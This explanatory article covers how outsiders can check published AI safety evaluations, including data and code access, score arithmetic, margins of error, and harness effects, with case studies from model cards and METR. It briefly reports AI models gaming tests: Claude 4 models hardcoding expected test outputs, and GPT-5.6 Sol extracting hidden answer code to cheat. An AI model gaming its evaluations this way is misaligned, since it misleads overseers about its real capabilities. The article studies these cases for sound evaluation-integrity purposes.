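# Access to raw data and analysis code for verifying published AI safety evaluations

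## What is there to check in a published safety evaluation, and what are the levels of access?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. Typical subjects are biological weapons, computer break-ins and the ability to act for long stretches without supervision. Developers publish the results in a model card, a document that describes a model and the tests it went through, also called a system card, safety card or model report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, treats these as one kind of document. Companies cite the results to support claims about a model's risk, and several developers' safety policies tie safeguards and release decisions to them.

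Outsiders often see only a number, an error margin and a few paragraphs of description, without the records of what the model did or the code that turned those records into the number. Most reasons for checking the records and code are mundane. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, list coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping among the causes of results that nobody can reproduce, and note that many of these are unintentional. McCaslin and colleagues recall more serious cases, in which Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. A developer that tests its own product and reports the results has a similar opportunity to manipulate or obscure them, whatever its intentions.

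### From test item to safety claim

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer has 46 test items for a dangerous skill. It runs its new model on each item 10 times and has another model grade the 460 transcripts. The model card reports a score of 42.0% ± 4.5 points, and the developer concludes that the new model is below its danger threshold of 50%.

The first things to check are the test items, each of which is a question or task with an answer key or a rubric (a list of what a good answer must contain). Their number and selection both matter, since a developer that runs only the hardest part of a longer test will get a lower score. The test's name is not enough to identify the items, because the developer may have changed them. For its o3 model card, OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, to open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such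 a change can improve a test, but outsiders can only follow it if the developer documents it.

Another thing to check is which version of the model the developer tested. It may be an early snapshot, a near-final one or the model eventually released, with or without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. With the safeguards on, a low score can mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it refused to answer.

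Code then presents the items to the model and gives it tools, such as a web search or a program that executes commands. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, call the infrastructure around a test the evaluation harness and include grading in it. It helps to treat grading separately, because an outsider can repeat it without running the model again. During a run, the model writes something, often including reasoning, and calls a tool. It then receives the result and writes again, repeating this loop until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A run can take anywhere from a few calls to thousands of steps.

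A transcript is the full record of one run, and it contains much that a pass/fail score omits. For example, a coding model gets the same score whether it fixed a bug by understanding the program or by finding the finished patch in the project's version history.

A grader then turns each transcript into a grade. The grader can be a script that compares the answer with a key, a set of automatic tests, a human expert or another model with a rubric. Grading goes wrong often enough that Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision next to the model's submission. They give the example of a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, which led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also point to the common practice of scoring a refusal as a failure. When a model does the grading, it also matters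 which model it is. McCaslin and colleagues cite work in which automated graders recognised models of their own family and scored them more favourably.

Evaluators decide which runs and questions to exclude before they compute an average, because runs can crash, questions can be ambiguous and answer keys can contain mistakes. These exclusions can change the result a lot. Kirgis and colleagues read the transcripts of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which a model plays an airline's customer service agent, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. The published measure was the share of tasks that a model solves on all five attempts. Calculated from the same transcripts, the average across models was 20.8% with the flawed tasks and 40.0% without them.

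The summary figure comes next, usually a mean with some measure of uncertainty, and the safety claim is based on it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, why, and whether they fixed those scores before running the test. Such a threshold is a judgement about the world outside the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe a chain of inferences from score to capability, and from capability to usefulness in practice and to safe deployment. Any of these inferences can be wrong, and no script computes them.

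### What counts as data and what counts as code

Raw data are the unsummarised records of an evaluation. For a benchmark (a fixed set of items that a model answers by itself), these are the items, the transcripts and the individual grades. Analysis code consists of the scripts that grade the transcripts, exclude some of them and compute the published figures.

The other common design is the human uplift study, which measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task over what they manage with ordinary tools such as internet search. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (RAND, 2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) gives separate advice for the two designs, and their materials differ enough to justify this.

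*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet without AI chatbots, and the other group of 77 had the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recorded chat logs, search histories and task outcomes, and assessors judged each task without knowing the participant's group. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 people in the AI group and 5 in the internet group achieved.

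Results can also depend on which participants are counted. Hong and colleagues analysed everyone they had randomised, and separately the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In the full group, 68.8% of participants with AI completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.059). Among the regular attenders, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues report both analyses. If they had reported only one, a reader would have needed the participant records to work out the other.

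| Step | Benchmark | Human uplift study | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Test items with answer key | Task descriptions and success criteria | Raw data |
| The set-up | Model version, safeguards, running code | Recruitment, training, permitted tools, model versions | Neither: description and running code |
| The attempt | Transcripts | Chat logs, search histories, attendance, laboratory results | Raw data |
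| The verdict | Grade for each transcript | Assessor's decision for each participant and task | Raw data |
| Rules for grading and exclusion | Grading script, grader's prompt, filters | Scripts that define who counts in which analysis | Analysis code |
| The published figure | Script for the mean and the error margin | Scripts for the statistical models | Analysis code |

Some items are hard to classify. A rubric that human graders read is a document, but the same rubric in a grading model's prompt is part of the analysis code. The code that runs the test fits neither category. Several evaluation frameworks are public, including Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Readers who know which framework a developer used know something about how the test ran, but they still lack the transcripts and the scripts for exclusions and error margins.

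### The four cases of access

The level of access to an evaluation depends on whether outsiders can obtain the raw data and whether they can obtain the analysis code. Either can be available without the other, so the levels don't form a single scale. There are four cases: neither, code only, data only, and both.

All four combinations of access to data and code occur in practice. Miske and colleagues searched for the data and code behind 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and wrote to the authors when necessary. They obtained both for 122 papers, only data for 24, only code for 24, and neither for 430. (These counts follow the accepted manuscript, which has 146 papers with data; the published version has 144.) If researchers generally shared one before the other, either the data-only or the code-only group should be close to empty, and neither is.

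A checker's work depends on which materials are available. With both data and code, the analysts in this project ran the original code on the data and adapted it where it failed. With only data, they wrote new code from the description in the paper, which succeeded less often. With only code, they had nothing to run it on, though for some papers they could rebuild the dataset from its original sources. Rebuilding the data has no good equivalent for a model card, because the transcripts of an internal evaluation exist only where the developer and its contractors keep them, whereas a public source can outlive the paper that used it. An outsider who reruns the test gets new transcripts, which is a different kind of check.

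Which of the two middle cases is more useful depends on the suspected problem. Checking whether the grader marked correct answers as wrong requires transcripts. If the problem is an odd exclusion rule, a reader may find it in the code within minutes and might never work it out from the data.

Data can also be shared at different levels of detail. Miske and colleagues counted both raw data and prepared data, meaning data that the authors had already cleaned or condensed. For a benchmark, the equivalent of prepared data is a spreadsheet with one grade per run and no transcripts. An outsider can use it to recompute the average and the error margin, but cannot tell whether a single grade was right. Since one model card can report dozens of evaluations, the level of access applies to each evaluation separately. For example, a developer may share everything about a public coding test and nothing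 about a test on pathogens.

### Who gets access

Miske and colleagues came across 11 economics papers whose data were under legal or ethical restrictions. They counted the data as unavailable but noted that someone might in principle get permission to access them. So it matters who a developer shares with, as well as what it shares.

Access can be public, where anyone can obtain the material, or vetted, where named reviewers can obtain it under agreed conditions. Much of the writing on AI evaluation assumes something like vetted access for the sensitive parts. Kirgis and colleagues propose gated access to transcripts for independent evaluators, to address worries about trade secrets, privacy and the leaking of test items into training data. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), calls for the "secure release" of evaluation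 data and code. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave hazardous details out of the card if it gives them to an independent party and prints that party's statement about them, an arrangement known as attestation.

A government body is a special case of the vetted reviewer, since it may have legal powers and security clearances that a university group lacks. Governments and the public can receive quite different material. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy, which the company may since have replaced, that promises the public summaries of its capability reports and lists government entities among the recipients of evaluation results. A full description of access therefore states which audience receives which material, such as analysis code for everyone and transcripts for two named institutes.

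All of this is separate from access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where an outsider sends questions to a model and reads the answers, from "outside-the-box" access to things like source code, documentation and logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists model access and organisational access as two requirements for outside scrutiny. A subscription lets someone question a released model but doesn't give them the 460 transcripts behind the invented 42.0%, which a reviewer could regrade without using the model. A new run of the evaluation also may not test the model described in the card, since *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that providers update models during outside evaluations and, under heavy load, swap in weaker versions without notice.

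### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replication" loosely. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that studies and promotes research transparency, once ran "reproducibility projects" that collected new data, though most people would call that replication. Its *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) gives definitions that fit model cards well.

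A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. Strictly, checking this requires both the raw data and the analysis code, although a checker with only the data can try to rebuild the analysis from a good description. For AI evaluations, Paskov and colleagues also include the computing environment and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) alongside the input data and code. They also ask for the stored outputs of any step involving chance that nobody can repeat exactly. Grading by a model is often such a step. The model may grade the same transcript differently on a second run, so a checker needs the original grades as well as the grader's prompt.

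A result is robust if the same data lead to the same conclusion under a different defensible analysis. Checking this requires the raw data. The original code helps, mainly by showing which choices the developer made and therefore which alternatives are worth trying. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts per study independently reanalysed the original data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. Outside analysts cannot do this for the results in a model card if the transcripts are private.

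A finding is replicable if new data on the same question lead to the same conclusion. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. To replicate a safety evaluation, a checker doesn't need the original transcripts, but does need access to the model, the code that runs the evaluation or a close description of it, and either the test items or enough detail to write comparable ones. In the invented example, a second batch of 460 transcripts from the same 46 items would be new data in a narrow sense, and 46 new items on the same skill would be a harder test of the conclusion. Replicating an uplift study requires new participants and the old models, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

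In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that these three properties are distinct forms of evidence and that none ranks above the others. For example, a result can be reproducible but fail to hold with new data. They adapt their transparency rules from existing open-science guidelines.

A result can also pass all these checks when the test measures the wrong thing. Kelly and colleagues treat this separately as a question of construct validity, meaning whether an outcome measure captures the ability people care about or only a proxy that is easy to score. Half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline were flawed, yet an outsider with all the data and code could have reproduced the average of 20.8% exactly. Reading the transcripts revealed the flaws, so raw data do help in judging validity, but reproducing a number is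 not evidence that the test is valid. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can fully meet their own standard with a badly flawed evaluation, provided the card tells outsiders enough to see the flaws.

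## What can a reader verify when neither data nor code is shared?

A reader who has only the model card can still check whether each score is possible for the number of trials, whether the margins of error fit the sample sizes, and whether the figures agree with one another and with the conclusion. For some tests, the reader can also rerun the evaluation.

### Whether the score is possible

The invented model card reports 42.0% ± 4.5 points on 46 items. If it had left out the number of runs per item, a reader might assume one run each. The score would then be impossible, because 19 correct answers out of 46 give 41.3% and 20 give 43.5%. With 10 runs per item there are 460 trials, and 193 successes give 42.0%. (This assumes that the grader marks each run as a pass or a fail. With partial credit, almost any score is possible.)

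The check gets weaker as the number of trials grows. With 46 trials, only 47 of the 1,001 percentages with one decimal place are possible, so the check would almost always catch a mistyped figure. With 460 trials, 461 of them are possible, and nearly half of all mistyped figures would pass. If the developer rounds to whole percentages, the check can't rule out any figure for 460 trials.

Researchers have automated a version of this check for tests in which a model sorts cases into two classes, such as harmful and harmless requests. The method in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) looks for a set of whole-number counts of right and wrong decisions that would produce all the reported scores. If there is none, the experiment as described can't have produced those scores. *mlscorecheck* (2023), which presents software for such checks,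 reports that earlier checks found systematic flaws affecting more than 100 papers on a single problem, tracing blood vessels in images of the retina.

### Whether the margin fits the sample

The usual formula for a 95% margin gives 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 460), or 4.5 points. This matches the card, so the developer apparently treated the 460 runs as independent. But ten runs on one item may give very similar results, because some items are easy for the model and others are too hard for it.

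In the extreme case, each item has the same result in all ten runs. Ten runs then give no more information than one, so the effective sample is 46 and the margin is ± 14.3 points. The interval would run from about 28% to 56% and include the danger threshold of 50%. This exact case is ruled out because no whole number of items out of 46 gives a score of 42.0%, but a very similar one is possible. The model could have solved 19 items every time, one item three times in ten and the other 26 never, which also makes 193 successes and leaves the margin at about ± 14 points.

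Between these extremes, the margin is 4.5 × √(1 + 9ρ), where ρ measures how alike the runs on one item are, from 0 (no more alike than runs on different items) to 1 (always the same result). The interval reaches 50% once ρ passes about 0.24, which happens when the success rates of individual items have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. That spread is not unusual. For example, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy, 7 of 13 medium and none of 4 hard hacking challenges set by the security firm Pattern Labs. A reader of the invented card therefore has serious reason to doubt its conclusion but cannot settle the question. A list of the success rates for all 46 items would be enough to settle it.

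Model cards handle this differently. OpenAI computes its intervals by resampling the attempts at each problem. It acknowledges that this captures the variation between attempts but not all of the variation between problems, so the intervals can be too narrow. In the all-or-nothing case, where every attempt at a given problem has the same result, the method would give a margin of zero. That is reasonable for describing how the model does on these particular problems, but the safety claim is about the skill they are meant to test.

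Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% ± 0.30% of clearly harmful requests, in a test with tens of thousands of prompts per model. For 20,000 independent prompts, the usual formula gives a margin of ± 0.17%. A reader can only guess why Anthropic's margin is wider, but perhaps it allows for similar prompts in several languages.

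### Whether the figures agree

Readers can see some contradictions at a glance. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* describes a chart of "coding deception" rates in which GPT-5 was labeled 50% and o3 47.4%, but o3's bar was about three times as tall. A reader could tell from the chart that a bar or a label was wrong, but not which one.

For the Claude 4 card, Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that had no honest solution, for example because a test contained a deliberate bug. It measured how often the models cheated, such as by writing code that returned the expected answer for that one test, and whether telling them not to cheat helped. In the original edition of May 2025, Anthropic reported that this instruction cut the cheating rate from 47% to 5% for Opus 4 and from 45% to 10% for Sonnet 4. In the caption, it described these as reductions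 of over 9 times and 4.5 times, which matches the percentages, and suggested that Opus 4 might be the more steerable model.

In September 2025, Anthropic corrected the figures to 51% and 19% for Opus 4, and 51% and 7% for Sonnet 4, but left the caption unchanged. With the corrected figures, the instruction reduces the rate by a factor of 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 now has the lower rate with the instruction, which contradicts the remark about steerability. A careful reader can notice that the caption is outdated, but could not have found the original error this way, because the incorrect 5% agreed with the surrounding text. Checking for consistency can reveal typing and editing errors, but not mistakes made before anyone drew up the table.

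### Whether the conclusion follows from the threshold

In the invented card, the conclusion follows from the printed figures, since the whole interval from 37.5% to 46.5% is below 50%. The same comparison is worth doing on real cards and takes only a minute.

For its long virology tasks, for example, Anthropic set two limits. A score below 50% would rule out the level of capability that requires stronger safeguards, a score above 80% would count as evidence for it, and anything between would require more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task and 63.5% on the other. Anthropic correctly concluded that the model remained below the upper limit, but both scores are also above the lower one. These two tests therefore didn't rule out that level of capability, and the decision to release Sonnet 4 with the weaker safeguards had to rest on other evidence in the card.

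### Running the test again

An outsider can rerun a test to produce new records in place of the developer's only if the test items are public, the same version of the model is still available and the card describes the set-up in enough detail. Many tests of dangerous capabilities don't meet these conditions. Developers often run them on internal "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer even unsafe requests. On OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats, the helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% in every category, while the versions OpenAI was preparing for launch refused all the questions about operational planning. An outsider who ran those questions on the released model could get a far lower score even if neither side made a mistake.

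Readers cannot rerun OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the test on laboratory protocols, even though it is based on a public benchmark. OpenAI rewrote 108 questions that the research organisation FutureHouse had published, and had 19 scientists with PhDs take the new test for comparison. It reports that every model scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%, and that only a helpful-only o3 with internet access reached their median score of 42%. The original and OpenAI's later web edition both show the models' scores only in a bar chart, so readers have to estimate them from the height of the bars.

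An outsider can rewrite the same public questions, but the new wording, answer key and grader would differ from OpenAI's. The one version that reached the experts' median is also unavailable. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) praise OpenAI for flagging the change of format very clearly, but that description doesn't include the changed test itself.

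A test's format can determine what an evaluation finds. Reed and colleagues give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The two results are compatible, since the easier format may no longer have distinguished between the models.

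For this reason, a mismatch between a rerun and a model card proves little. Two honestly reported batches of 460 runs on the invented test could easily differ by 6 points by chance. Small changes to the test can also produce differences that chance doesn't explain. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August with Claude Opus 4.1, reported that the older Opus 4 gave 97.27% harmless responses when retested on harmful requests, down from 98.43% in the May card. The rate of harmful responses had risen from 1.57% to 2.73%, well beyond the stated margins. Between the two tests, Anthropic had covered more policy areas, replaced some prompts and switched to testing only in English. If an outsider had published the lower figure without knowing about these changes, it would have looked like a failed replication.

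Grading methods also change. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5 for deception and contributed the results to OpenAI's model card. Apollo explains in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that it later rewrote the prompt for its grading model and adopted a stricter definition of deception in one of the test environments.

A close match is more informative, since new runs are unlikely to reproduce the published score by chance. It makes a typing error or an invented figure unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a fault that both runs share, such as a wrong answer key.

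### What the Claude 4 trial reveals

Human uplift studies are rarely practical to rerun, so readers depend on the published figures. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and found a published trial from only one, Anthropic.

The trial in the Claude 4 card tested whether AI helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4. It also reports uplift, the ratio of each Claude group's average to the control group's, as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Both ratios match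 the reported averages, allowing for rounding.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger and released the model with stronger safeguards.

Readers can find a problem with the upper limit using simple arithmetic. The control group averaged 25% and no plan can score above 100%, so the ratio could not exceed 4, and no model could have reached 5 in this trial. The Claude 4 card's account of the trial doesn't define "raw uplift". If the term means the difference between the two averages, it could not exceed 0.75, so a model could not have reached the limit on it either. It might instead mean the average score of the group with AI. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7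 Sonnet system card*, which describes an earlier round of the trial, set a limit of 80% on that average, which a model could have reached.

It doesn't define the "±" either, and the interpretation for Sonnet 4 depends on it. There are three usual meanings:

- **Standard error:** This is very unlikely. With nine people in the control group, it would imply a standard deviation of about 39 points between individual scores. Some people with only the internet would then have needed nearly perfect plans, yet Anthropic reports that every participant made critical errors.
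- **Standard deviation between participants:** The 95% interval for the ratio is then roughly 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4.
- **95% margin for each average:** The intervals become roughly 1.4 to 4.4 for Opus 4 and 0.9 to 3.0 for Sonnet 4.

These are approximations for groups of nine. Opus 4's interval includes the limit of 2.8 on both plausible readings, which supports Anthropic's caution. Sonnet 4 is clearly below the limit on only one reading. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot of the model that was probably less capable than the released one.

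A reader also cannot tell from the published averages whether one or two exceptional participants produced most of the difference, whether the groups were equally skilled at the start, or whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from which group. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the results again in words and a chart, without individual scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite this trial as a test that can provide valuable information, but say its value may be limited if third parties cannot scrutinise its methods.

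The ratio also depends on the rubric. The earlier card reported a ratio of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the Claude 4 card reports 1.53 for the same model because Deloitte had updated the rubric. If the old rubric raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, the ratio would be about 3.5, well above the limit of 2.8. The new rubric may be better, and the proportion may not hold for Opus 4. To find Opus 4's ratio under the old rubric, someone would have to regrade both the Opus 4 plans and the control plans.

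## What does analysis code add when the data stay private?

Suppose the developer in the invented example publishes its analysis code with the model card but keeps the 460 transcripts private. Readers still can't check any of the grades, but they no longer have to guess how the developer got from the grades to 42.0% ± 4.5 points, because the scripts contain most of the rules it applied.

### What the scripts settle

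The first thing analysis code adds is the scoring rule, including whether a run can earn partial credit or only a pass or a fail. A reader with only the card has to assume this. If a model does the grading, the code also shows which model it is and what instructions it receives, such as whether to accept a correct answer that the tested model reached by a wrong method.

Some runs don't end in a normal answer because the model refuses, the program crashes or the model cheats. The developer has to count these runs as failures, drop them or repeat them. In the invented example, the reader learns from the code that refusals count as failures. Dropping them would raise the score, and if there were 74 refusals, it would reach the danger threshold of 50% (193 successes in the remaining 386 runs). The reader would need the transcripts to find out how many refusals there were.

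Analysis code can exclude items by a general rule, such as dropping every item with a disputed answer key, or by a list of item numbers. Readers can judge whether a rule is reasonable. A bare list is less useful because it shows how many items were excluded but not why.

The code also shows whether the developer treated all 460 runs as independent when calculating the margin of error, as the card's figures suggested. It doesn't show how similar the results of the ten runs on each item were, so the reader can't calculate the correct margin without the data.

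### One set of runs, several scores

When a model attempts each item several times, a common summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For an item with n recorded runs and c successes, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs that all failed, so the fraction is the share of picks with no successes.

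For an item with 10 runs and 3 successes, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%, when k = 1. When k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. A cruder formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 83.2% for the same runs. If the developer requires all five attempts to succeed, as in the τ-Bench Airline figures, the item scores zero.

The invented card's 42.0% is its average pass@1. Its average pass@5 depends on how the 193 successes are spread over the 46 items. If the model solved 19 items in all ten attempts, one item in three and the rest in none, pass@5 is 43.3%, which is below the danger threshold. If it solved every item in four or five of the ten attempts, pass@5 is 98.0%, far above the threshold. Pass@5 describes what someone can do with the model if they can try five times and recognise a good answer, so the choice of k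 matters for the safety claim. A reader can see from the code which k the developer used, but needs the grades to compute the score for another k.

### Testing the code without the data

An outsider can run the scripts on made-up data, provided the developer has documented the input format. The simplest test uses a file of 460 invented results with 193 passes, which should produce 42.0% ± 4.5 points. The outsider can then change one thing at a time. Relabelling 74 of the failures as refusals should leave the score at 42.0%. If it rises to 50.0%, the code drops refusals, regardless of the method described in the card. Rearranging the passes so that runs on the same item nearly always agree should widen the margin to about 14 points. If it stays at 4.5, the code does not account for the similarity between runs.

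Made-up results can't test a grader, which needs real text. An outsider can get that text by running a public test on a released model, then put the transcripts through the developer's scripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn Inspect's nested logs into tables with one row per evaluation, sample or message. The outsider can also grade the transcripts by hand and count how often the developer's grader gives a different grade. This error rate may not carry over to the private evaluation, because a "helpful-only" model answering questions about pathogens writes very different text from a released model that refuses them.

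### How METR's treatment of cheating changed a result

METR publishes a measure called the time horizon, which depends heavily on its analysis. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR runs each model several times on a suite of software tasks and fits a curve to the results:

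p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

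| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure can understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

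Readers learned all this from METR's text. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers might not have been able to find the problem from its analysis code. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores. The results go through the analysis code only after that, so a cheating attempt may already be recorded as an ordinary failure when it reaches the curve-fitting script.

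### A mistake in the statistical model

METR's other case was an error in the statistical model itself. Until 3 March 2026, its script fitted h and β to the results with a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too flat. METR (2026) explains in a research note that the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon of weak models and raise that of strong ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, without any change to the runs or grades.

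METR describes the penalty as a mistake, unlike the debatable choices examined in the same note. Some of those choices affect the results more than the penalty does. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, cuts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the alternative results stay within METR's published intervals, but those intervals often span a factor of two in each direction.

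METR also tried its model on altered data, changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be fairly flat to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. An outsider with only the code could have discovered this behaviour by running it on invented results.

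### What METR had published

METR shares data as well as code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, points to a public repository with code for reproducing its figures. When it released a larger task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) said that the repository held data for both the old and new suites. The penalty was presumably in the public code for about a year before METR corrected it. Publishing code makes such mistakes easier to find, but only if someone checks it.

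An outsider can refit the curves but can't judge whether most of the tasks were fair, because METR has published the statements and solutions for only 34 of the 228 tasks. In its progress report for June 2026, METR (2026) also mentions the open-source release of Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations, but Hawk doesn't contain the results of any particular evaluation.

Outsiders may have had less to work with for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no entry in the list of updates on METR's time horizon page as of 2 September 2026. They had the method for recomputing the 11.3-hour figure, but perhaps not the data from the runs.

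### What code alone cannot show

The usual way to confirm that the published script produced the published figure is to run it on the original data, which outsiders cannot do when the data are private. The developer may have used an earlier version, corrected a number by hand or tidied the code before release. Cryptographic methods can also prove that a stated program produced a result.

A reader also cannot tell whether the inputs were complete. If the developer in the invented example had run each item 15 times and passed only the 10 worst runs to the script, the script would still average 460 results correctly.

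Human judgements can also be made outside the code, as in METR's reviews of cheating. These judgements may matter more as evaluators move to open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. A script that averages such judgements doesn't show how the researchers reached them.

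### Why the running code matters too

Analysis code starts from finished transcripts. The code that runs the evaluation determines the model's inputs, memory and available actions, so changing it can change the score even if the analysis stays the same. METR found a modest effect of this kind when it moved from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect. On the original task suite, the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 minutes with Inspect. The intervals around these estimates overlapped widely, but a paired comparison of task scores showed that o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria.

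The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports a much larger effect. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals a player has to work out. It tests general reasoning rather than safety, but safety evaluations have the same problem.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in its memory. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second, but this explains little of the gap. At "max", Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none",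 it still scored 96.7%.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The score rose to 38.3% on the same metric when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but it reasonably points out that these settings match its own products. In a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability, a harness that gives the model less memory than the product does could make the model look safer than it is.

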